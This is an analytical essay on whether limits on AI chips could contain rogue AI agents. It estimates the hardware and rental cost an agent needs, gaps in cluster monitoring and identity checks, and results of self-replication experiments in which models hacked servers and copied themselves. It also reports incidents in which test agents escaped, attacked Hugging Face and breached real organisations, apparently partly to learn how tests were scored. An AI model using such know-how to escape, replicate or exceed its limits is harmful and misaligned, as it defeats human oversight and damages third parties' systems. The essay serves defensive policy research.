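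The remaining reason is that small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. An agent running on eight chips uses less than a tenth of that number. Governments could therefore be very good at finding data centres and still miss nearly every place where one agent might run.

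A single copy of a leading model would fit under the limit. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, which leaves around 280 gigabytes of the permitted memory for the model's working data. Two smaller models could run side by side on eight chips each. Barnett doesn't do this calculation but reaches the same conclusion, and thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

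The draft treaty would let its technical body reduce the limit, for instance to 8 H100e. An ordinary eight-H100 server would still be exempt on speed, because the rule applies only to clusters above the limit. If the memory limit were also halved, to 640 gigabytes, the largest open models would no longer fit within it unless compressed, though smaller ones would. Monitoring every eight-chip server would require an even lower limit, and governments would have to search for clusters that Scher and colleagues already expect to be hard to find.

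Monitoring might not expose a rogue agent inside a declared facility either. Inspectors would mainly check that nobody was training a new model, and the draft treaty lets people keep running existing ones. An agent running an existing model on rented chips could look like any other customer. The treaty might therefore guard nearly all the world's chips against training but far fewer against use by rogue agents. Scher and colleagues chose this focus because, like Barnett, they aim to prevent the training of dangerous models so that governments need not control inference.

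They also reject the argument that new chips will soon outnumber old ones, so tracking only the new ones would be enough. They think the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. They don't expect many unmonitored chips to remain once governments have catalogued the larger clusters. For a blockade, whether that expectation is correct matters more than the exact limit. If 0.1% of 20 million H100e stayed in small private clusters, the owners would be breaking no rule, and their chips could run 2,500 agents using eight chips each.

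### Measures beyond denial

Michael Vermeer's RAND report *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), which Barnett cites, examines what governments might do against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Besides the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and the internet shutdown that Barnett mentions, it covers using specialised AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer chose options that one actor could in principle carry out alone and quickly.

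All three have a mixed chance of success and risk serious collateral damage, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*. A worldwide internet shutdown doesn't look feasible because there are so many cables and alternative routes. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also damage other electronics on the ground, and Barnett notes that some data centres are shielded against it. These drawbacks are a reason to tolerate an imperfect blockade, since hardly any government would accept such damage to remove a few surviving agents if they were only a nuisance.

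### Why an agent may be easier to cut off than a state

The record of the chip controls may be too pessimistic a guide to how well limits would work against a rogue agent, because the buyers in China had advantages that an agent would lack. They were companies, or had companies acting for them, with bank accounts, addresses and staff. Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips, and in both, registered companies bought tens of thousands of chips from established suppliers. An agent with no legal identity could not sign purchase contracts in its own name or take delivery of a server. The buyers' chips were also safe once they reached China, because American officials could not go there and take them back.

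Detection does much more damage to an agent that rents computing power than to a chip smuggler. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can shut off cloud access at any stage, while a government cannot retrieve exported chips. Epoch's central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, often long after the chips have gone, and those chips keep working. If an agent had a 25% chance of being discovered each month and lost its machines every time, it would have only a 3% chance of keeping the same machines for a year. This calculation does not cover whether it could replace them quickly enough.

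But an agent needs about eight chips, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands China's buyers wanted. Large purchases attract attention. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese customer was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff, but Epoch still counts the 2,400 chips as diverted. Its list also includes a merchant with 60 chips and a college student with six. If orders of thousands got through under a state's scrutiny, a blockade seems unlikely to stop every case involving eight.

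How much computing power a rogue agent could use also depends heavily on whether people help it. A cloud company that discovers a rogue agent among its customers has strong reasons to remove it. Bitcoin miners, by contrast, kept their machines running because they profited from them. Someone who owned 16 H100s and wanted to host an agent would already have a legal identity and would have no landlord who could cut the power.

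## Measurements of the hardware one agent needs

The calculations so far assume eight accelerators per agent. A leading open model needs about eight chips to hold its weights, but one copy can serve many agents at once, so eight per agent is too high. Eight H200s can run about eleven agents at a useful speed, and newer servers can run far more. The 200,000 H100e that a 99% blockade would miss could therefore support hundreds of thousands of agents instead of 25,000, though still on about 25,000 separate servers.

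### Memory for the weights

The numbers that make up a model's weights are its parameters, and the memory they take up is simple to calculate:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with a billion parameters takes up 2 GB. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits reduces that to 1 GB, and rounding to 4 bits reduces it to 0.5 GB, usually with some loss of accuracy.

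Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. (A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) The model therefore uses only a small fraction of its parameters to process each token, but it has to keep all of them in memory because the router may select any of the experts for the next token.

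Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Its weights take 1,050 GB at 8 bits and 525 GB at 4 bits. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and an H200 has 141 GB. The table shows how much memory a server with eight of either would have left after loading the weights.

| Precision of the weights | Eight H100s (640 GB) | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
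|---|---|---|
| 8 bits (1,050 GB) | 410 GB too little | 78 GB left |
| 4 bits (525 GB) | 115 GB left | 603 GB left |

The real margins are smaller because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors, which add roughly a tenth to the model's size, and the software that runs the model needs some memory too. On eight H100s, the 115 GB margin would shrink to about 60 GB.

Guides to running an earlier Mistral model are consistent with this arithmetic. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, so at 8 bits it is slightly too big for eight H100s. Nvidia's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* recommends H200s or newer B200s for the 8-bit version and allows H100s only for the 4-bit one. The 16-bit version needs more than one server. vLLM is a popular open-source program for running models, and its guide, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, describes running the 4-bit version on four B200s,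 though this setup works best with fewer than 64,000 tokens of text.

Some capable models fit on a single chip. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, which take up about 60 GB at 4 bits each. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* lists one B200 as enough if the user accepts a shorter context. The weights would also fit on one H100, judging by memory alone.

The next table compares open models of different sizes at 4 bits, before the extra tenth for scaling factors.

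| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Left on eight H100s | Left on eight H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 60 GB | 580 GB | 1,068 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 268 GB | 756 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 115 GB | 603 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | does not fit | 328 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | does not fit | does not fit |

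A model can run on fewer chips, but more slowly. A server can keep the experts in its ordinary memory and send them to the accelerator as the router selects them. Mistral Large 4 would need to move up to 24.5 GB per token over a link that carries about 64 GB a second, so one accelerator would produce two or three tokens a second. An agent that could tolerate this speed would need far fewer than eight accelerators.

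### Memory for context, and speed

An agent's context is everything the model takes into account at a given step, including its instructions, the files it has read and the results of its earlier actions. The server stores intermediate results for each token of context so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the context, and each agent needs its own.

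Tests by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, allow a rough estimate of its size. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, found that a server with eight B300s could keep about 43 million tokens of context in its accelerators' memory while running DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 22 million for a server with eight B200s. The B300 server has about 750 gigabytes more memory, so each additional token took up roughly 35 kilobytes.

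If Mistral Large 4 needs about the same memory per token, the 60 GB left on eight H100s would hold 1.7 million tokens. An agent working with 27,000 tokens would use about 1 GB, and one working with 131,000 would use 4.6 GB. The model allows up to a million tokens, which would take 35 GB, so the server would have room for only one agent with a full context. Models differ widely in how much memory their context takes. In some layers of Qwen3.5, for example, the stored data stays the same size however long the context becomes.

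Speed depends largely on how fast the chips can read their memory. To produce one token for one agent, they have to read Mistral Large 4's 49 billion active parameters, which take up 24.5 GB at 4 bits each. Eight H100s can read about 27,000 GB a second, so in theory they could produce at most about 1,100 tokens a second. If they had to read all 1.05 trillion parameters for each token, the limit would be about 50. Real speeds are far lower because the chips also have to exchange results and wait for one another. But even a small fraction of 1,100 tokens a second is enough for an agent, so memory capacity usually determines the minimum number of chips.

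### How many agents share one copy

When several agents use the same copy of a model, the server can read a block of parameters once and apply it to tokens from all of them, so each additional agent needs much less hardware than the first. Each agent still needs memory for its own context, and beyond some point the agents slow one another down. The useful measure is how many agents a server can run at a stated speed per agent.

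*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports such a test. The company recorded agents fixing problems in public software projects, then replayed the sessions on different servers, adding agents until the responses became too slow. Requests contained about 27,000 tokens on average and up to 131,000. In the slowest tier, an agent could wait up to ten seconds for the first token of a reply. The required speed after that was 20 tokens a second according to Artificial Analysis, but 30 according to Nvidia's account of the same benchmark. Three-quarters of requests had to reach the required speed. Even 20 tokens a second is about 900 English words a minute, much faster than a person types.

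In that tier, DeepSeek V4 Pro supported 1.4 agents per H200, or about 11 on a server with eight. In a rack of 72 newer GB300 chips, it supported 57.5 agents per chip, or 4,140 in total. The table compares these results with those of Quilici and colleagues for the same model.

| Hardware | Agents or sessions | Speed for each |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s | 11 agents | at least 20 or 30 tokens a second |
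| Eight B200s | 196 sessions | not stated |
| Eight B300s | 384 sessions | not stated |
| Rack of 72 GB300s | 4,140 agents | at least 20 or 30 tokens a second |

The sessions in the middle rows are not equivalent to agents working without a break. Quilici and colleagues replayed recorded sessions in which their own staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They kept the original timing of the requests, so some of the 384 sessions would have been idle at any given moment. But their contexts were longer, with a median of 88,000 tokens per request.

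The H200 figure may be too low. Nvidia tuned the software for its GB300 result, but Artificial Analysis set up the H200s itself and warned that they may have more room for improvement. Some of the gap between the H200 and the GB300 comes from the hardware, because the model leaves an H200 server little memory for context. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that the server can move part of the context into ordinary memory, but that delays become unreasonable as more users are added.

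Published throughput figures can greatly overstate how many agents a chip can serve if they count the tokens agents read as well as the tokens they write. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* gives 63,313 tokens a second per B300 when each user gets 80 tokens a second. A figure this high almost certainly includes the tokens read. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* says that its own throughput figures do, even for text the server has already processed and stored. In the sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed, the median request had about 200 tokens of input for every token of output. At that ratio, eight B300s could keep only about 30 agents writing at 80 tokens a second, whereas dividing 63,313 by 80 would give 791 per chip, or more than 6,000 on eight chips. More than 30 agents could be connected, many of them waiting for a program to finish or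 a message to arrive.

Faster agents also take up much more of a server. When SemiAnalysis raised the speed per user from 80 to 223 tokens a second, total throughput per chip fell by a factor of 17.

The number of agents the leftover chips could run depends on the type of chip and how the chips are connected. If the 200,000 H100e missed by a 99% blockade were all H200s in eight-chip servers, they could run about 280,000 agents. If they were GB300s in full racks, they could run several million, because each GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and supports many more agents. Chips scattered across separate servers would run fewer agents. SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K2.5 processed up to 12,587 tokens a second per chip in a rack of 72 linked chips, but 4,021 per chip on a separate B200 server.

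The agents' survival depends more on the number of servers than on the number of agents. Eleven agents on one server all stop when its owner switches it off, so they are hardly safer than one agent, though they can do eleven agents' work until then. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would still allow such a server, because its eight H200s come to 8 H100e and 1,128 GB of memory, below both of the treaty's limits for unmonitored clusters.

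### What a server costs to rent

At $2 to $3 an hour for each chip, eight rented GPUs cost about $11,700 to $17,500 a month. If eleven agents shared an H200 server in that price range, each would cost $1,060 to $1,590 a month. If the hourly price of a chip was a little over $2 in 2024 and has since risen by 30%, eight GPUs now cost about $15,000 to $16,000 a month.

Newer hardware could make each agent much cheaper. At the $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for a B300, a server with 384 sessions would cost $46 a month per session. That is a low estimate, because the speed is unknown and many sessions would be idle. But if the server ran only 30 agents, working at 80 tokens a second, each would still cost only about $580 a month.

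Mistral's prices for using its own servers are a partial check on these figures. Mistral Large 4 costs $2.10 per million tokens of output and $0.07 per million tokens of input that the server has already stored. An agent that wrote 30 tokens a second all month and sent a request with 27,000 stored tokens every 15 seconds would pay about $166 for output and $331 for stored input, or roughly $500, plus a charge for new input. It would have no copy of the model and would depend on Mistral to keep serving it. But these prices suggest that a server full of customers costs hundreds of dollars per agent each month rather than thousands.

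A lone agent on a rented server would have to cover the whole bill. It could start ten more agents on the same server for almost nothing, but they would earn their share of the bill only if it found them useful work. A second server would cost at least another $11,700 a month, so agents short of money would probably fill the first one before renting it, even though that would leave them all in one place.

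### How the hardware for a given ability shrinks

The best open models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind the closed models with the highest published scores. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the two groups on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Between January and late May 2026, the best open model was on average 8 points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months over the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

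The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. Edwards and Emberson counted an open model as having caught up if its score was not significantly below that of the earlier closed model. If they required a higher score, the lag would be six months. They also warn that developers sometimes don't publish their best models, so the true gap may be larger.

Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 comparison of cyber skills in which GLM-5.3, the best open model, was six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because outside companies often host the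 open models and may run them badly.

GLM-5.3 takes up 372 GB at 4 bits, so it fits easily on eight H100s. On these estimates, a skill that only the leading laboratories have today could be available on one or two ordinary AI servers in four to eight months.

Models that run on a gaming card are further behind. In its newest general comparison, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters from July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 75% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer.

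More recent scores suggest that the lag was still about a year or slightly less in early 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, which take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits each and fit in the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090. Epoch AI gives the model an ECI score of 144.9, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), a leading model of February 2025, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released that April. The comparison is rough because the uncertainty interval for Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151, and Epoch scored the version that Alibaba hosts, which may differ from the downloadable one.

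If this pattern holds, an ability that needs a data-centre server this year could run on a gaming card next year. The millions of gaming cards that chip counts leave out would then matter much more to a blockade. Even if a government kept c constant for data-centre accelerators, its blockade could become less effective each year as the hardware it did not cover became good enough to run an agent.

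The best open models need more hardware than they used to because they have grown, even though the hardware needed for a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 GB even at 4 bits, which is more than Barnett's estimate of one terabyte for the leading open models. It would exceed the draft treaty's memory limit and does not fit on a single eight-B200 server.

### The estimates of 2023

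In 2023, people expected the requirement to be much higher. One participant in a forum discussion that year estimated that running GPT-4 took about 128 H100s, that human-level performance might need about 1,000, and that a superhuman system might need anywhere from 2,000 to 100,000. Since few places had clusters that large, the participant proposed that governments register them all. Another participant agreed that this could work as long as a dangerous system needed at least 1,000 GPUs, but expected that number to fall, and said that almost any room in a developed country could house a system that needed only ten.

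The estimate of 128 chips was probably too high as a minimum even then. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a number OpenAI has never confirmed. At 16 bits each, the parameters would take 3,600 GB, which is the memory of 45 H100s. At 4 bits each, they would fit on 12. A company serving millions of users might well use 128 chips together because that is faster or cheaper per user, but one agent wouldn't need that many.

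Better small models have since reduced the requirement much further. Google's Gemma 2, released in June 2024 with 27 billion parameters, could run on one gaming card. It slightly outscored the GPT-4 of June 2023 on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and scored 36% to GPT-4's 31% on GPQA Diamond. The hardware needed for this level of performance had fallen from a supposed 128 H100s to part of one in about a year, though neither test measures whether a model can act as an agent.

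By April 2026, models that could run on a single server were far more capable than GPT-4. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it fits on eight H100s with some room for context. It scored 151.6 on the ECI, compared with 126.0 for the original GPT-4 and 150.0 for GPT-5. An estimate that a system as capable as GPT-5 would need hundreds of chips would therefore have been too high by more than a factor of ten. This doesn't settle whether the estimate of 1,000 H100s for human-level performance was wrong, because current models beat most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy.

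### Why eight chips may not be enough

An escaped model from a leading laboratory might be much larger than the open ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their strongest models. Quilici and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 are in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but they do not explain the basis for that estimate. A model of that size would need two servers with eight H200s each at 4 bits per parameter, or three such servers at 8 bits, and would cost $23,000 to $53,000 a month to run.

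Older chips may also run such a model poorly, even when they have enough memory. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that H100-generation chips run Kimi K3 poorly, partly because nobody has written suitable software for running it on them. A capable agent might write that software itself, but it would already have to be running somewhere to do so.

A 99% blockade wouldn't be enough to prevent survival even if the agent's model were ten times the size of Kimi K3. At 4 bits, the model's weights would need 175 H100s, so 200,000 leftover chips could hold about 1,140 copies. If only 1,000 chips were left, they could hold five copies, and 100 chips couldn't hold any. The size of the strongest models therefore matters most when the blockade's coverage is very high or when agents can use only a small rental market. Each copy would also need its 175 chips in one well-connected cluster.

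Difficult tasks can also take far more tokens than the benchmark tasks do. An agent may reason at length, try several approaches and start assistants to work on parts of the problem. Eleven agents writing 30 tokens a second each produce about 28 million tokens a day. If a task took a billion tokens, the server would need five weeks to finish it. A laboratory with a thousand such servers could finish it in less than an hour if the work could be split evenly among them. An agent with eight chips could still run, but it might work too slowly to respond to people trying to shut it down.

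The weakest part of the case for a very low minimum is the assumption that an agent on one chip could look after itself. When Qwen 3.5 Flash came out, it was about 12 ECI points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.5 times the average gap between open and closed models. Survival requires long sequences of actions without a fatal mistake, so a modest difference in reliability can matter a great deal. An agent that completes each necessary step 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a hundred in a row, but at 97% the chance falls to 5%. Real agents can notice some errors and try again, so both figures are too pessimistic. Whether a model fits on a gaming card can be calculated from its memory requirements, but only replication experiments can test whether it could find and keep another card.

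## Replication experiments and incidents with real agents

In laboratory tests, AI models have broken into GPU servers, installed working copies of a model there, and had those copies do the same to the next server. The researchers chose the servers in advance and made them easy to break into. Outside the laboratory, agents attacked several companies in 2026, but they were running on hardware their developers supplied. None of those incidents involved an agent sustaining itself on chips it had rented or seized.

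### Copying from server to server

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran the fullest test so far. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set up two simulated machines on a GPU server. One ran the agent, and the other ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second machine and install a model there, with the software that lets it act. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

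The open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their developers keep their weights private, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The table leaves out runs in which a model refused the task.

| Model | Ran on | Took control of the target | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | one A100 | 36% | 0% |
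| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one A100 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | one A100 | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | two H100s | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's service | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's service | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's service | 97% | 81% |

GPT-5.4 also reached 33%, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded. The samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B made 16 copies in 48 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 22% to 47%.

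Breaking in was usually easier than getting the copy to work. Opus 4.5 took control of the target every time but seldom finished the installation. Opus 4.6, released three months later, usually finished it. Air and colleagues attribute most late failures of the Qwen models to full context windows and file transfers that timed out. Better software could probably reduce these failures.

Refusals lowered the overall rates. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it made a copy in only 7% of all runs. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, and an agent already trying to spread would presumably not refuse.

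The hardware was modest. Air and colleagues put the rent for an A100, the H100's predecessor, at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $730 to $1,460 a month. An eight-chip server costs at least $11,700. Qwen3.6-27B is also small enough to fit on a top gaming card, although the researchers did not test it on one. If one chip is enough, the 200,000 H100e left by a 99% blockade could hold at least 200,000 copies of a model this size, though each would be much less capable than the leading models.

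Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each machine had a single A100 or H100, and each target had a different flaw. Nobody intervened after the first prompt. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

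If each hop worked a third of the time, as in the single-hop tests, only one chain like this in 27 would get through three hops without a second attempt. The researchers saved the larger Qwen model's successful copies and used them for the next round of attempts. The success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The copies took control of their targets more than 90% of the time, so most failures again happened during installation.

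Real servers would be much harder targets. Palisade's test servers each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection. The prompt named the target, and every target had enough GPU memory and disk space for the model. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable GPU servers on the internet is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. On the other hand, they did not train any model for the task, and such training might have raised the success rate.

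Nobody tried to remove the copies, so the results don't show how long one would last. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for an agent to copy itself. A cloud company that monitored its own GPUs might detect a copy sooner, because the agent has to transfer a very large file (119 GB for the larger Qwen model) and then keep the chips busy. But transfers of this kind are also routine in AI work.

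An agent that breaks into a server doesn't rent it, so identity checks on renters would not stop it. Protection against such an agent depends on how well owners secure and monitor their machines. People could also give the agent what it lacks, including a list of targets. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using AI agents than about agents spreading on their own.

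### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade built a public simulator that applies its measured success rates and copying times to a longer chain. According to The Decoder, Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours in the simulation. The simulation assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers stress that the figure is an upper limit.

A simple calculation gives almost the same number. Suppose that every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and that 81% of attempts succeed. Each round then multiplies the population by 1.81, and twelve hours contain 16 rounds:

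1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,000

The next table repeats the calculation with the other success rates from the experiments.

| Success rate per attempt | Copies after twelve hours |
|---|---|
| 81% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 13,000 |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 100 |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first server) | 16 |
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third server) | 2 or 3 |

The 81% rate is hard to justify for a whole chain because Opus installed copies of Qwen. From the second hop onwards, Qwen would do the work, at Qwen's success rate. To maintain Opus's rate, each copy would have to run Opus, which would require stolen weights and probably much more than two H100s. If the copies used Opus through Anthropic's service instead, Anthropic could stop them all by cutting off their access.

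The simulator's unlimited supply of targets is a bigger problem, because a blockade leaves a finite number of chips. The table shows a scenario in which each copy takes two H100s, as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did, and the population grows at the simulator's rate until it fills every chip the blockade misses. It uses the stock of 20 million H100e.

| Coverage | Copies that fit | Hours until no chips are left |
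|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100,000 | 14.5 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 11.6 |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 8.7 |

At 99.9% coverage, the remaining computing power cannot run the simulator's 13,000 copies. At 99% it can, but growth stops less than three hours after the population reaches that size. Raising coverage reduces the final number of copies but does little to slow the spread. The population doubles every 53 minutes, so it reaches a limit ten times lower only about three hours sooner.

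Real growth would slow well before the chips ran out, since more and more of the servers an agent tried would already hold a copy or have an alert owner. Most servers would also be better protected than Palisade's. If only one server in a hundred were equally vulnerable, a 99% blockade would leave room for 1,000 copies instead of 100,000. If an agent also needed ten minutes to rule out each unsuitable server, it would search for about 16 hours on average before finding one it could use, with a roughly even chance of finding one within twelve hours.

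### Renting a machine and keeping it

An agent that rents its chips needs a different set of skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested these skills in 2025 with *RepliBench*, which contains 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services where it could.

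The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The scoring was generous because a model passed a task if any of ten attempts worked, so a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a better than even chance of passing. An agent on its own might not get ten attempts, especially if a mistake lost all its money or revealed its presence.

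The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and choosing suitable machines. But they failed completely at a simple identity check and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The results suggest that in early 2025, identity checks on small tenants would have stopped most agents without a human helper. Such checks may stop fewer now, because AISI expected newer models to do much better.

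In the accompanying paper, *RepliBench*, Black and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. AISI also warned that a model could pass every task separately and still fail to combine them. AISI's later results show rapid progress on the separate skills. Air and colleagues report that AISI's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

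### Replication without data centres

All of these tests rest on the assumption that an agent needs data-centre hardware. If it could run on household electronics, even a blockade of every accelerator would not remove it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, examined this possibility in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). The team concluded that small models may be months away from replicating on devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. Its evidence comes from separate tests, and no small model completed the whole replication process in any of them.

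In one test of installation, the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, these included Apple computers, a Google TPU and a PC with a gaming card.

In another test, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each and ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. That is about a fiftieth of the 20 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis required of each agent. At that rate, a task of a billion tokens would take about 80 years.

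The spreading test used eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had removed the devices' access protection, so they regard the results as an upper bound. GLM-5.2 was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each one. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. A blockade that cut off GLM-5.2's server would therefore have stopped the spread.

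Zhou and Freeman expect models with up to 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They base this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability rather than replication. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, says he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied self-spreading malware since the early 2000s, also expects self-replicating models to arrive, but he points out that the break-in was trivial and finds the term "self-replicating" misleading when a model is split among several devices.

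Anthropic considered two million of these household devices, about as many as the Kimwolf malware infected at its peak. They could hold 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, one for every 15 devices, but Tom's Hardware reports that their combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100s. That is 0.02% of the computing power that a 99% blockade would miss. The devices would therefore matter very little to a government that wanted to limit how much rogue agents could do, but one that wanted to remove every copy would have 133,000 more to find.

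The spread would also be slow. At the speed of the TV boxes, Anthropic estimates that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device, and Gemma4-26B-A4B would need 71 to 150 hours. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years of work, but the new copies would share it. If the population doubled every three to six days, one copy could become 133,000 in about 50 to 100 days. It would take longer if each of a copy's 15 boxes needed its own set-up. Defenders would have weeks to respond, and the heavy traffic between boxes sharing a model would help them find the infected ones.

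For now, the chips in data centres are still the right ones to deny to agents, because only they can run a model that has completed the sequence. If models small enough for household devices reach GLM-5.2's level, as Anthropic expects, a blockade of accelerators could still keep rogue agents slow and weak, but it could no longer reliably eliminate them.

### Agents on their developers' chips

The largest incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed that the agents had escaped from an isolated test environment, according to Android Authority. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them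 apart. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

These agents did not need to find chips, because OpenAI was running them. If they used as much hardware as the agents in Artificial Analysis's benchmark, 1,200 of them would have needed about 860 H200s or 21 GB300s. Either amount is at most 0.05% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Even 1,200 agents working together would therefore be very hard to detect from a large developer's total chip use.

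OpenAI would be an obvious member of any blockade, yet it took a week to connect its own agents with an attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The incident partly supports Ngo's view that large operations attract attention, but Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI, which owned the chips, knew that its agents were responsible.

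OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems in six of them, across three incidents. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left them connected. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic says that these evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure, separate from its sensitive internal systems.

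In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). An agent can therefore affect many machines that could never run it. A blockade wouldn't protect those machines directly, but it could cut the agent off from the chips it runs on.

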